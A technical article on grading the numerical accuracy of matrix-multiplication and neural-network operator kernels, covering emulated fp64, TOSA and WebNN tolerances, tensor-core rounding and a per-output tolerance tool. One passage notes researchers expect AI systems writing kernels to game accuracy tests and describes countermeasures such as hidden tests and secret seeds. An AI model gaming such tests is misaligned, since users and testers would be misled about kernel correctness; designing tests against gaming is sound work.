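| Strassen with outer scaling and clearing | 0 | 0 | 8 |

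Test 1c was originally designed to detect Strassen's algorithm, but it also detects the emulated kernels because they turn the eight tiny values into zeros. It therefore distinguishes an ordinary floating-point GEMM from both.

### Tests with a wide range of sizes

Test 2 targets the shared scale. In version 2a, x is a row of random numbers between 1 and 2, and D is a diagonal matrix of powers of two, from extremely small to extremely large. Every row of A is x·D and every column of B is D⁻¹·xᵀ. The factors cancel, so each entry of the product is the sum of the squares of x, which an ordinary GEMM computes easily. An emulated kernel keeps the large entries of A but discards the entries of B that they should multiply.

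The score for this test is the error divided by u·|A|·|B|, and at n = 32 grade A requires a score below 32. The ordinary loop scored 1.59. Both Ozaki kernels returned only zeros, a 100 per cent error, and so scored 1/u, or 9 × 10¹⁵. Strassen's intermediate products overflowed to infinity, and combining them gave NaN. Inner scaling then defeated the test by undoing D. With it, the Ozaki kernels scored 0.03, better than the ordinary loop, and Strassen scored 35.6, just above the limit for grade A.

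Test 2b cyclically shifts each row of A and each column of B by a different amount, then shuffles rows and columns. Every row and column now holds the full range of entry sizes, so no diagonal scaling helps. The Ozaki I score went back to 9 × 10¹⁵ with or without inner scaling, Ozaki II did worse, and Strassen scored about 10²⁹⁰, while the ordinary loop scored 3.27. Test 2c flips the signs of some entries to catch any kernel that switches to ordinary arithmetic only when all entries are positive.

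Test 3 distinguishes grade B from grade C by scaling the rows of matrix A and the columns of matrix B over a huge range, which leaves grade B's requirement unchanged in relative terms. At n = 32, the limit for grade B is 1,024. Ozaki I scored 163, Ozaki II scored 35, and plain Strassen scored 10²⁸³. Strassen with outer scaling narrowly missed grade B with a score of 1,200.

Matrices with high condition numbers, an older kind of difficult test, do not expose emulation. The condition number measures how strongly a matrix amplifies small disturbances. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at AMD, multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10¹⁷. The accuracy of the emulated kernels depended only on the number of slices or remainders. When the team applied inner scaling by random powers of two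 between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ, native fp64 results did not change, but results from a public Ozaki II kernel visibly diverged from the correct answer at m of about 34. They also found that Ozaki II returned identical bits on three GPUs from two vendors, while native fp64 GEMM did not. They add that this reproducibility is not evidence of correctness, and in the scaling experiment a reproducible kernel did return wrong results.

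### Grades of production libraries

Demmel and colleagues graded Netlib's reference BLAS, BLIS, OpenBLAS, Intel's oneMKL and NVIDIA's cuBLAS on square matrices of size 32 to 1,024, with entries as large as 2⁵⁰⁰ and as small as 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. All five earned an A at every size and scale. The research versions of Ozaki I and II earned a B, and Strassen a C. The two Ozaki kernels, which use emulation, got the lower grade because of the range of the inputs, and both earned an A on unscaled matrices.

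Testing larger sizes partly addresses DBLAT3's weakness with blocked code. The error patterns of BLIS, OpenBLAS and oneMKL change at size 256, where those libraries begin to split the sums into blocks. The pattern for cuBLAS does not change, probably because its blocking threshold is above the sizes tested. The sweep also used only powers of two, so it missed the dimensions just above and below a block boundary.

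### NVIDIA's emulated DGEMM

The A for cuBLAS is of special interest because NVIDIA's library does emulate fp64. The feature arrived in version 13.0 Update 2 of the CUDA toolkit, and NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* promises accuracy equal to or better than native arithmetic by default. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, describe how. Before multiplying, the library scans A and B for infinities and NaNs, which the slices cannot represent, and uses native fp64 if it finds any. It then estimates how many extra bits the fixed-point numbers need. For one row x and one column y the estimate is

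ESC = (largest exponent in x) + (largest exponent in y) − (largest exponent among the products xₖyₖ)

ESC stands for exponent span capacity, and the library adds 1 to it for safety. For the row (1, 2⁻⁶⁰) and the column (2⁻⁶⁰, 1) of the earlier example, ESC is 0 + 0 + 60 = 60. With the safety bit and the 53 bits of fp64, the kernel needs 114 bits, which takes fifteen slices instead of seven. The number of slice products grows with the square of the number of slices, so the work rises more than fourfold. If emulation would be slower than native arithmetic, the library falls back to native fp64.

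Computing ESC exactly would take about as many steps as the multiplication, so NVIDIA's engineers group the numbers into blocks and use only the largest and smallest exponent of each. They prove that this shortcut can overestimate the number of bits needed but never underestimate it. The checks take less than 10 per cent of the run time, even with the slice count forced to its usual minimum. The emulated DGEMM runs up to 2.3 times as fast as the native one on the GB200 and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, which has little fp64 hardware.

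Schwarz and colleagues first graded the kernel on Test 2 with n = 1,024, gradually widening the range of the inputs. Without the fallback to native fp64 arithmetic, the error became large as soon as the range exceeded the available bits, but with the fallback it stayed as small as that of an ordinary GEMM. They then tested random matrices with entries between 0 and 1, where they confirmed that the library never fell back, and the emulated kernel met the requirement for an A at every size. The A on the hardest inputs is therefore due to native fp64 arithmetic and the check that selects it.

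Much of the guarantee therefore depends on the check, which the outside grading hardly tests. In the sweep by Demmel and colleagues, the first step beyond unscaled matrices is a range of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. By the formula above, Test 2 then needs some 200 extra bits, for which emulation is almost certainly too slow. The sweep skips the inputs in between that need only a few extra slices, where an underestimate would do harm. When Demmel and colleagues deliberately gave the library a false range, its errors matched those of the research Ozaki I kernel. They treat the reliability of the range estimate itself as outside the scope of their tests and list it as an open problem.

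The grade also depends on the settings. Bayraktar (2025), in *Precision Redefined*, states that the library will fail the emulation test if a user forces a fixed number of bits, because it uses the number requested. Fixing the number can make a program faster. For the materials-science program Quantum Espresso, NVIDIA reports a speedup of 1.5 times with the automatic choice and nearly 3 times with 39 bits, with the program's outputs still agreeing to 12 significant digits at 39 bits.

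### Why a pass is not a proof

A failure in the tests by Demmel and colleagues is conclusive, because it gives an input on which the kernel breaks the bound. A pass is weaker evidence, and they claim the grade only for the matrix sizes and hardware tested. Even for those, a black-box test would probably miss a library that chose among its algorithms at random, or deliberately returned a wrong answer with very low probability.

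They therefore assume an "honest" provider, one that wants the fastest kernel that reaches a promised accuracy and may use slower code on difficult inputs, as NVIDIA's fallback does. A dishonest provider, or an honest but mistaken one, recognises the published test matrices or a slightly larger set and runs slow, accurate code on those, but uses fast, inaccurate code on other difficult inputs.

They try to make such recognition slow. They expect any quick check, with about n² operations, to be triggered by most difficult inputs and by many easy ones, so the cheat would lose its speed. They say this is an intuition they have not proved. NVIDIA's check takes on the order of n³ operations yet under 10 per cent of the run time, which suggests that the time a check takes may not deter anyone. But a developer willing to accept that much extra run time could use NVIDIA's method and deserve the grade.

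Demmel and colleagues propose making the tests even harder to game by hiding several of them in random rows and columns of one larger matrix, partly because they expect the most aggressive gaming from AI systems that write kernels to pass a test. Testers can supply their own random seeds to the test code, and Demmel and colleagues advise keeping these secret. They also invite other researchers to publish new ways of gaming the tests, as security researchers publish attacks, and expect to strengthen the tests in response.

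## Public references and conformance tests for AI operators

The BLAS tests and the accuracy grades cover matrix products. A language model also uses attention, normalisation and activation functions. No single public program has the standing of the reference BLAS for these operations, though four projects come closest.

| Candidate | Maintainer | What it specifies | How a tester judges a kernel |
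|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch eager execution | PyTorch Foundation | Documented behaviour, no error limits | Comparison with default tolerances for each number format |
| ONNX reference evaluator and backend tests | ONNX, a Linux Foundation project | Each operator in prose and in Python | Stored examples, by default to one part in a thousand |
| StableHLO interpreter | OpenXLA | Written semantics, no general accuracy guarantee | Comparison with the interpreter, to a tolerance the tester picks |
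| TOSA | Arm | Pseudocode and an error limit for each operator | Exact match for integers, error limit for floating point |

Researchers write most models in PyTorch. Its default "eager" mode runs each operation as the program reaches it, with a separate kernel for each, and developers of fused or compiled kernels usually compare their results with those from this mode. The separate kernels are often highly tuned, and many call cuBLAS or oneMKL, so eager mode is less simple than the reference BLAS. According to PyTorch's documentation, results may also change between releases and platforms.

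ONNX is a file format for moving models between programs. Its reference evaluator is written in plain, readable Python, which makes it the closest equivalent to the Fortran BLAS. But the default tolerance of its backend tests is about 17,000 times the unit roundoff of fp32, so a kernel that loses half its digits can still pass. StableHLO, a set of operations that frameworks use to pass programs to compilers, lets the implementation choose the order of additions in a reduction. Only the fourth candidate gives a numerical error limit for each floating-point operator.

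### What TOSA requires

The chip designer Arm publishes the Tensor Operator Set Architecture (TOSA), a set of basic operators that compilers can reduce most neural networks to. Arm wants results to be consistent across CPUs, GPUs and dedicated AI chips. Kunze (2021), presenting the project for Arm, said the aim was to test a network once for all compliant devices.

For integer operators, the rule comes close to achieving that. Every result must match the specification exactly, and one design principle is that all kinds of chips must be able to do this efficiently. However, any output is acceptable for a calculation labelled unpredictable in the specification, such as one that overflows its integer format.

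Arm's specification requires floating-point operators to stay within an error limit around a reference value. This value is the result of carrying out the operator's pseudocode in fp64, in the stated order and with rounding to nearest at each step. Until March 2025 the specification used the term "reference implementation", which Arm (2025) replaced with a description of the arithmetic. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculation, and a fault in Arm's own program does not become part of the definition.

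The most important limit is for dot products, which cover matrix multiplication and convolution. Let s be the fp64 reference value for a sum of n products xₖwₖ plus an optional extra term b, called the bias, and let ŝ be the kernel's output. In version 1.0 of the specification the kernel passes if

|ŝ − s| ≤ 2·m·max(u·G, t)

G = |x₁|·|w₁| + … + |xₙ|·|wₙ| + |b|

Here u is the unit roundoff of the output format and t is its smallest normal number, below which the format loses precision. When the kernel adds in the output format, m is n + 1, one for each product and one for the bias. The factor 2 allows for hardware that does not round to nearest, whose error in one step can be twice as large.

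G is the gauge from DBLAT3, but here the threshold grows with the length of the sum, so correct kernels do not fail on long sums. The fp64 reference is so much more precise than fp32 that its error hardly matters. A pass therefore shows that the kernel's error is bounded on the inputs tested.

If the kernel adds in a longer format than it stores, m is smaller. For a bf16 output with an fp32 running sum, m is n divided by 256, rounded up, plus 1. A sum of 1,000 products then has m = 5 and a limit of 3.9 per cent of the gauge. A correct kernel of this kind rounds to bf16 only once, with an error of at most 0.4 per cent of the result, so a faulty kernel can be much less accurate and still pass.

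Two statistical checks tighten the test. Let e be the error of one output divided by max(u·G, t), and let T be the number of outputs in the test. Then

Σ e² ≤ 1.6·m·T

and, for three of the prescribed data sets,

|Σ e| ≤ 4·√(m·T)

The first check assumes that rounding errors are roughly independent. If each of m roundings contributes an error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is m/3. Arm rounds this up to 0.4·m, then multiplies by 4 to allow for other rounding modes. The second check tests whether errors lean in one direction.

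For 1,000 products and 10,000 outputs in fp32, the limits are 2,002 for a single e, about 40 for the typical e, and about 1.3 for the average with signs kept. A kernel that always rounds its partial sums downwards could meet the absolute limit on every output and still fail the second check. DBLAT3 has no comparable check because it keeps only the worst ratio.

Convolutions, which slide a small set of weights over an input, have a looser rule by default. Before computing G, the tester replaces every input value with the largest value in the whole input. For example, if a filter averages nine neighbours and the input is 1 everywhere except for one value of 1,000, the right answer far from the large value is 1. The allowed error there is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ under the strict rule and 1.2 × 10⁻³ under the default. This loosening resembles the step from grade A towards grade C, and it accommodates fast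 convolution methods that mix distant inputs before multiplying. A model's author can require the strict rule by setting the local_bound attribute.

The strict rule always applies to operators without that attribute. One of the data sets consists of sums in which every product has a zero factor, and in fp32 the permitted error on such a sum is around 10⁻³⁵. A Strassen kernel would almost certainly fail this test, as it did in the similar tests by Demmel and colleagues.

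Activation functions have their own error limits. Arm's 2023 draft *Introduction* stated most of them in ulps. An ulp (unit in the last place) is the gap between neighbouring numbers in a format. The draft allowed an error of half an ulp for an addition and 5 ulps for a logarithm. For the exponential, the permitted relative error was proportional to 1 + |x|, because a small relative error in x causes a relative error about |x| times as large in eˣ.

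A test suite accompanies the TOSA specification. According to Arm's *TOSA Reference Model*, the test runner first executes each test on Arm's reference program in a precise mode to get the expected values, then executes it on the implementation under test. Positive tests must produce a result, while negative tests contain an illegal argument and must end in an error, much like DBLAT3's error-exit tests. The test generator picks random shapes from a seed, and Arm recommends varying the seed because unusual shapes often expose faults.

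A compliant kernel must pass the suite, but the specification states that its tests are not exhaustive and that a kernel may pass them without being compliant. The error limits and most of the tests apply to single operators. A chain of operators complies if some chain of compliant kernels, in the same precision or higher, could have produced its result. This definition is sensible for fused kernels but hard to check from the outside.

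### How the limits moved

Arm has changed the floating-point limits many times, usually to accommodate hardware. In the 2023 draft, the dot-product limit was m instead of 2·m, and the limit on Σ e² was a quarter of its present size. The same year, Symes, in *Main Conformance*, adjusted the limit for chips that replace very small numbers with zero. Arm (2024) found in September that one requirement was too tight for bf16 and set a minimum error allowance of 20 ulps. The 2025 change log describes the limit for the sine function as stricter than some implementations allow, and records an increase in another limit so that standard GPU functions can pass. The Arm release notes for version 1.0 list larger permitted errors for the logarithm, sine, cosine, exponential and several other operators.

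The largest step came in November 2025. *feat(cts): Relax abs_bound for FP32 DOT_PRODUCT* (Tayler Lessa, 2025) loosened the absolute limit in the test suite to match a specification change that allows a kernel to accumulate an fp32 dot product in bf16. Tayler Lessa proposed the change for the main branch on 6 November and for the release branch on 11 November, and Arm (2025) released the tools on 25 November.

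The unit roundoff of bf16 is 65,536 times that of fp32. Under the old rule, an fp32 sum of 1,000 products could be off by about 0.012 per cent of the gauge. A bf16 kernel that adds a thousand ones and returns 256 is off by 74 per cent. Any limit designed for fp32 arithmetic would reject that kernel, and passing a limit loose enough to accept it is weak evidence that any other kernel is correct.

If the formula used bf16's unit roundoff, the absolute limit would be at least as large as the gauge for sums of 127 or more products, and a kernel that always returned 0 would satisfy it on every input. The limit on Σ e² would also have to rise, or kernels that add in bf16 would still fail. With both limits raised, the kernel that returns 0 would also pass the statistical checks on long sums of terms with random signs, where the true answer is small compared with the gauge. It would fail only on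 data whose terms mostly share a sign.

The change is consistent with version 1.0, which states that the precision requirements may change while Arm tests more implementations and will be frozen within a major version once several implementations have met them. A standard that no chip meets is of little use, and a vendor whose hardware adds in bf16 can reasonably claim that its users accept the loss of precision. But "compliant" now covers kernels of very different accuracy, so a user who stores numbers in fp32 to get fp32 sums cannot infer from a pass that the kernel added in fp32.

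Johnson (2025), in *feat(cts): Relax BF16 ULP compliance for ADD, SUB and MUL*, later proposed looser bf16 limits for addition, subtraction and multiplication. In January 2026, Hutton (2026), in *[mlir][tosa] Add support for fp32 accumulators in fp8 convolution operations*, updated a compiler to match a specification change that permits more precise sums for 8-bit floating-point inputs. Version 1.1 of the specification was still a draft in May 2026. A certificate that cites TOSA therefore has to name the versions of the specification and the test tools.

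### Microsoft's tolerances by operator

Microsoft met the same problem earlier with DirectML, its Windows library of machine learning operators, which runs on GPUs from several vendors. On GitHub, wchao1115 drew on the DirectML conformance suite to advise the designers of WebNN, an interface for running neural networks in web browsers. The advice was to use double-precision results as the baseline, because they stay the same as hardware changes, and to give each operator its own tolerance in ulps. Chai Chaoweeraprasit, who led Windows AI development at Microsoft, made the same case in *Conformance Testing of Machine Learning API*, a set of slides for the web standards body W3C.

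The method needs a tolerance for each operator. Robinson (2022), in *Operator Tolerance Conformance Considerations*, allows one ulp (unit in the last place) for each step that can round. Copying or reshaping data involves no such steps, so the tolerance is 0. A linear activation function has two. Softmax, which turns a row of n scores into probabilities, has 3n + 3, made up of a subtraction, an exponential and an addition for each score, and three more steps to finish. Robinson concedes that this is not a rigorous proof, but prefers it to "pulling numbers out of thin air". In Robinson's experiments, long sums and products stayed within about n/3 ulps even when every rounding went the same way.

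The WebNN tests use Robinson's count as the tolerance for softmax. For 1,000 scores, the tolerance is 3,003 ulps, which in fp32 is a relative error of at most 0.04 per cent. fp16 has only 1,024 steps of one ulp between a number and its double, so the same tolerance would accept anything from about an eighth of the right answer to nearly eight times it. A tolerance in ulps is useful only when it is small compared with that number of steps.

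Ulps also measure error relative to the size of the answer, which can be tiny when large terms cancel. In fp32, the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ can correctly come out as 0 or 1, depending on the order of addition, and those results are 1,065,353,216 ulps apart. Robinson avoids such false alarms by testing with inputs of one sign, or with whole numbers and powers of two, but this leaves out the inputs on which kernels differ most. TOSA's dot-product rule can include them because it measures error relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which cancellation doesn't shrink.

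The August 2026 draft of *Web Neural Network API* (WebNN; Hu and Robinson, 2026) also links to a test suite that all browser makers share.

### What safety certification asks

A buyer can learn from a conformance suite that a kernel passed a vendor-neutral test, but certifying an aircraft system requires an argument that the installed software does what its developers verified. The draft aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is being written by a joint group from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. It separates the trained model, which developers describe in a document, from the implementation that flies, and it distinguishes two ways of producing the implementation from the model.

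Under exact replication, the implementation fully preserves the meaning of the model description, so what the developers showed about the trained model also holds for the implementation. Under approximate replication, the implementation may deviate within stated limits, and the developers have to show that the properties they rely on still hold.

Whether a kernel can replicate a description exactly or only approximately depends on how much the description specifies. If it defines each operator over the real numbers, no floating-point kernel can replicate it exactly. If it also specifies the number formats, the order of additions and every rounding, exact replication becomes possible, but this amounts to requiring bit-exactness, which makes kernels slower. TOSA's integer rules suit exact replication well. Its floating-point rules can support only approximate replication, and they specify an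 allowed error for each operator but not how these errors affect the output of the whole model.

The general ONNX standard leaves too much undefined to support a certification argument, so a working group within the project is writing a safety-related profile, a restricted set of operators with tighter definitions. The group wants two engineers who implement an operator from the text alone to produce the same function, including in corner cases such as overflow. Certification arguments could then rely on a fixed text, which neither PyTorch's eager mode nor ONNX's stored examples provides.

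### When the reference is wrong

A reference is a program or a text, and both contain mistakes. Arm's test tools have had several mistakes in the part that decides whether a kernel passes. Tayler Lessa, in *Update conformance of dot product operations*, corrected a conversion factor for kernels that add in one format and store in another, as most bf16 kernels do. Arm also fixed the limit that the checker used for the sine of small values. Comparing outputs does not reveal a wrong limit. A limit that is too strict gets investigated when a vendor complains, but one that is too loose gives nobody a reason to look because every kernel passes.

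The dot-product rule in version 1.0.0 contains an example of the second kind. A comment in the pseudocode requires a sum whose products are all zero to return exactly 0. But an earlier line replaces every zero input with the smallest normal number before the program computes G, so G is never 0 and the program never applies that requirement. The error is harmless in fp32. In fp16, where the smallest normal number is 2⁻¹⁴, the formula for a sum of 1,000 products lets one entry of a large output be off by as much as 0.12 when the right answer is 0.

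A specification and an implementation can also disagree about what a kernel should compute. In April 2026, a patch for the LLVM compiler project proposed keeping the running product in fp32 when multiplying long rows of bf16 numbers, which is more accurate than keeping it in bf16. Hutton (2026), in *[mlir][tosa] Fix bf16 reduction accumulator widening*, pointed out that TOSA 1.0.1 seems to keep that product in bf16 and asked whether the deviation was intentional. Pinitas (2026) replied that the change was probably not the best way forward because it departed from the canonical definition. Both treated TOSA's pseudocode as specifying which precision to use, although a test of error against an fp64 result would favour the fp32 version.

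A second reference helps to find such problems, as it did for McKeeman's compilers. Arm's tools can convert single operations from TensorFlow and PyTorch into TOSA, run them on the reference model and compare the results with the framework's own. A person still has to interpret any disagreement. Arm notes that TensorFlow Lite and TOSA scale quantised numbers differently, so they can return different integers for the same operation even when neither has a fault.

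## Setting the tolerance for a low-precision kernel

Developers usually test a new kernel by comparing each element of its output with the value r that PyTorch computes in the same number format, and they accept a difference of up to atol + rtol·|r|.

PyTorch's comparison function, assert_close, sets atol to 10⁻⁵ by default, with an rtol that depends on the format: 1.6 × 10⁻² for bf16, 10⁻³ for fp16 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for fp32. These relative tolerances are about 4, 2 and 22 unit roundoffs, respectively. They don't depend on the operation, the length of its sums or the inputs, so test authors often replace them with their own.

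Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, up to October 2026, for changes to the tolerances in their tests. A detector found 125 changes that seemed to loosen a tolerance and 70 that seemed to tighten one. Shi checked a random sample of 40 from each group and confirmed 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings. At those rates, developers loosen tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tighten them. In the current code, 45 per cent of the relative tolerances for bf16 are at least as loose as PyTorch's default. One bf16 test in Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

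Many of these changes may be justified, since a test that rejects a correct kernel needs a looser tolerance. But, as with Arm's limits, people complain only when a tolerance is too strict, so tolerances that are too loose tend to stay.

### Why one tolerance does not fit

A test with a loose tolerance can miss a serious fault. vLLM has kernels for Mamba2, a type of model that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. The kernels process sequences in fixed-size chunks, and a wrong memory offset corrupted the output when a sequence with a saved state began inside a large chunk. For most chunk sizes, the test set both the absolute and relative tolerances (atol and rtol) to 0.5, so it accepted anything from 0 to 2 where the reference value was 1. It also compared only one output channel. The developers who fixed the offset cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01,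 but a second fault in the same code remained until a later release.

The reference can also be less accurate than the kernel. RMSNorm, a common normalisation, divides each row by the square root of its mean square plus a small constant ε. For one element of the gradient that training needs, Shi reports these bf16 results:

| Computation | Value |
|---|---|
| fp64 | 0.00146491 |
| Liger's kernel | 0.00146484 |
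| PyTorch in bf16 | 0.0018158 |

PyTorch's reference value is 24 per cent too high. By default, assert_close allows a difference of about 0.00004 here, and the kernel differs from the reference by nine times that, so the test rejects a kernel that is almost exactly right. It rejected every run of Liger's correct RMSNorm in bf16 and fp16. An fp64 reference, like the one TOSA prescribes, fixes this particular problem.

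The error of a correct low-precision kernel depends on the input. One cause is cancellation in a sum. Another arises in normalisation kernels, which divide by a value computed from the row and so magnify earlier errors when the row's mean square is close to ε. Shi emulated correct versions of the RMSNorm gradient kernel with different orders of addition and looked for the smallest setting of atol = rtol that accepted them all. Against the PyTorch reference, that setting was 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows close to ε. A developer who chooses 0.125 to avoid false alarms therefore sets a tolerance 20 times as large as these correct versions needed on ordinary inputs.

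### One matrix product, three answers

The hardware adds to this variation. GPUs multiply matrices in special units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. These units read low-precision numbers, add several products in one step and usually return an fp32 sum. They do not follow IEEE 754 for low-precision formats, and their makers publish little about how they round.

*FTTN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a matrix calculation designed to expose the differences. Each entry of the result is the sum of 2²⁰, −2²⁰ and 8,191 small products, of which 4,096 equal 2⁻⁵ and 4,095 equal 2⁻⁶. The exact answer is 191.984. NVIDIA's H100 returned 191.875 and AMD's MI100 returned 255.875. NVIDIA's V100 and A100, AMD's MI250X and a CPU all returned 0.

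Later work explains these numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, fed the units inputs on which different designs would give different results, built software models from the answers, and refined the models until they matched the hardware bit for bit on random inputs. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for AMD. For fp16 inputs they found:

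| GPU | Products added per step | Fraction bits kept when aligning | Rounding of each step's sum | Result (exact: 191.984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | Truncates | 0 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | Truncates | 0 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | Truncates | 191.875 |
| MI100 | 4 | All | To nearest | 255.875 |

To add several numbers at once, a unit aligns them with the largest and drops the bits that don't fit. When the largest is 2²⁰, the A100 keeps nothing smaller than 2⁻⁴, so it drops every small product and the answer is 0. The H100 keeps one more bit. In its first step it keeps the products of 2⁻⁵ and drops seven of 2⁻⁶, losing about 0.109 in total. The running total is then slightly below 2²⁰, which halves the value of the last retained bit, so the unit loses nothing more.

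The MI100 adds each group of four products exactly and then rounds to the nearest fp32 number. A typical group sums to 0.09375, which is one and a half times the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers just below 2²⁰. Each result is therefore a tie, and the tie rule rounds nearly every group to 0.125. The CPU's answer of 0 also comes from ties, because 2⁻⁵ is exactly half a gap and an ordinary loop rounds it away every time.

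All of these answers satisfy the classical bound, which allows an error of 512 for 8,192 products of this size. A test with the CPU as its reference would have r = 0 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, and would reject the H100's answer, which is the most accurate of the set.

GPUs from the same maker can also differ. AMD's MI100 adds exactly within each group, the MI210 and MI250 add in pairs and round after each addition, and the MI300 series aligns and truncates much as NVIDIA's units do but rounds the final sum to nearest. On 8-bit floating-point inputs, the H100's dedicated unit keeps only 13 fraction bits, while a different instruction on the same GPU converts the inputs to fp16 and uses the more precise fp16 unit. The result can even depend on which factors gave a product. If a V100 adds 2⁻²³ twice to 2.25, it returns 2.25 + 2⁻²² when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, and 2.25 when it came from 1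 × 2.25.

A developer may be able to see such effects without a data-centre GPU. In *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), Khattak and Mikaitis found that the RTX 3060, a consumer card, behaves like the A100 of the same generation on short formats. But a tolerance that suits these two GPUs may fail on an H100.

### Deriving a tolerance for each output

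Instead of choosing one tolerance, a tester can calculate how large the error of a correct kernel could be on the inputs of the test. Shi's program numoracle does this for every output element. The tester starts by writing the kernel's mathematics as a short reference program and labelling each operation with the format in which a correct kernel rounds. For the forward pass of Liger's RMSNorm in bf16, the steps are:

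1. Square the entries of a row and add the squares in fp32.
2. Divide by the length of the row, add ε and take the reciprocal square root, all in fp32.
3. Multiply the row by the result and store it in bf16.
4. Multiply by the model's weights in fp32 and store the output in bf16.

The labels make up the precision plan, which does not specify the order of the additions. A kernel that stores partial sums in a short format rounds in an extra place, so the tester has to give it a different plan. If the aim is to match a trusted implementation rather than the mathematics, the tester can also write that implementation's roundings into the reference program.

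numoracle then runs the reference program in fp64 on the test inputs. Next to each value v it keeps a bound on the error that a correct kernel could have made so far. Each operation updates the bound:

- Rounding to a format adds an error of at most u·(|v| + E), where E is the error bound before the rounding.
- A sum of n terms adds up to n new rounding errors, each at most about u times the sum of the absolute terms, whatever the order of addition.
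- Multiplying by an exact number scales the error by that number.
- A function such as an exponential scales the error by its slope at v. numoracle adds a remainder for the curvature and an allowance for the inaccuracy of the GPU's own function.

A worst-case analysis adds all of these errors as if they had the same sign, which gives the classical bound of about nu for a sum. Rounding errors normally have mixed signs and partly cancel. Higham and Mary showed in 2019 that if the errors are independent and average zero, then for long sums

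|ŝ − s| ≤ λ·√n·u·(|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|), approximately,

except with a probability of at most about 2n·exp(−λ²/2). With λ = 8, the probabilistic bound for 10,000 products is 800u instead of 10,000u. Below 64 products, the worst-case bound is the smaller of the two.

numoracle calculates both and uses the smaller. The error bound for an output element is

B = D + min(W, λR)

D covers errors that may all have the same sign, such as those of library functions. W is the worst-case total of the remaining rounding errors, and R combines the same errors as the square root of a sum of squares. The tester chooses δ, the acceptable probability of a false alarm for one call of the kernel, and numoracle sets λ = √(2·ln(8N/δ)), where N is the number of output elements. With a million outputs and the usual δ of one in a million, λ is about 7.7.

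The square-root rule is valid only for independent roundings, so numoracle also has to track roundings that several terms share. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3·2⁻⁹ to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the products. The single rounding error of 2⁻⁹ enters the sum 4,096 times, so the sum is off by exactly 8. Treating these as 4,096 independent errors would give a tolerance of only 1.42 and reject correct kernels. numoracle detects the shared rounding and allows 17.1.

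Tensor cores need special treatment because truncation always errs in one direction. numoracle includes the whole truncation error in D, which adds up to 2u times the sum of absolute terms for each truncation. On an A100 this is about 1,280 for each entry of the calculation by Li and colleagues. numoracle would therefore accept the A100's answer of 0, but also almost any other answer up to about that size. Inputs with such strong cancellation are a poor test of any kernel on that hardware.

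The last step is to compare the kernel's output o with v in two ways. In the bound check, |o − v| must not exceed B. The rounding-interval check uses the value just before the final rounding, v⁻, and its smaller bound B⁻, and requires

round(v⁻ − B⁻) ≤ o ≤ round(v⁻ + B⁻)

The interval check can catch errors that the bound check and PyTorch's default tolerance miss. Suppose v⁻ is 1.998 and B⁻ is 0.0001 in a bf16 test. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.9921875 and 2, and every value within B⁻ of 1.998 rounds to 2. A faulty kernel that truncates instead of rounding stores 1.9921875, an error of 0.0058. The bound check allows an error of about 0.0079 and PyTorch's default about 0.032, so both accept this result, while the interval check accepts only 2. When the error before the final rounding is at most an eighth of the gap between bf16 numbers, a truncating kernel fails the interval check on roughly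 a quarter or more of its output elements.

### What the false-alarm guarantee assumes

Shi proves that numoracle rejects a correct kernel with a probability of at most δ per call, under four assumptions:

- A1 (rounding): each rounding error is at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers, and its average is zero whatever the earlier errors were.
- A2 (hardware): the GPU's library functions and accumulators stay within the error limits that numoracle has on file for them.
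- A3 (domain): no value overflows, and no divisor, logarithm or root can leave its valid range within the error bounds.
- A4 (implementation): numoracle's own fp64 arithmetic is accurate enough for v and B, with a small margin.

A1 is an idealisation, because a real kernel makes the same rounding errors every time it gets the same input. It is plausible for random inputs but fails for structured ones. In the calculation by Li and colleagues, for example, the CPU loop rounds to nearest, as A1 requires, but it loses every small product in the same direction and returns 0. The error is 192, while the square-root bound with λ = 8 allows about 45.

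For this reason, numoracle has a fixed-input mode that drops the zero-average condition and uses B = D + W. This weakened detection only slightly on the kernels that Shi tested. The fixed-input mode detected as many faulty kernels on the main inputs but missed them on a few more individual runs. The probabilistic bound helps more with longer computations. Without it, the error bounds grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 for quantised matrix products and by 4.4 for the cross-entropy loss used in training.

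A2 depends on undocumented hardware behaviour. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's instruction manual specifies at least fp32 precision for the additions of one matrix instruction on the RTX PRO 6000, but does not specify the precision of the corresponding instructions on the B200 and B300. Published measurements have repeatedly needed correction. Li and colleagues concluded that the MI100 keeps three extra bits, but Khattak and colleagues found that it adds exactly. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier studies were wrong to conclude that tensor cores round towards zero. The units truncate each aligned term, which can push the result away from zero when terms have opposite signs.

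Random testing finds such mistakes slowly. One model of AMD's MI300 series matched the hardware on a million random fp16 inputs, but a later round of 1.25 million produced a mismatch. The final model matched on ten million. Khattak and colleagues calculate that the chance of a mismatch on one further input of the same kind is therefore below about 1.4 in a million.

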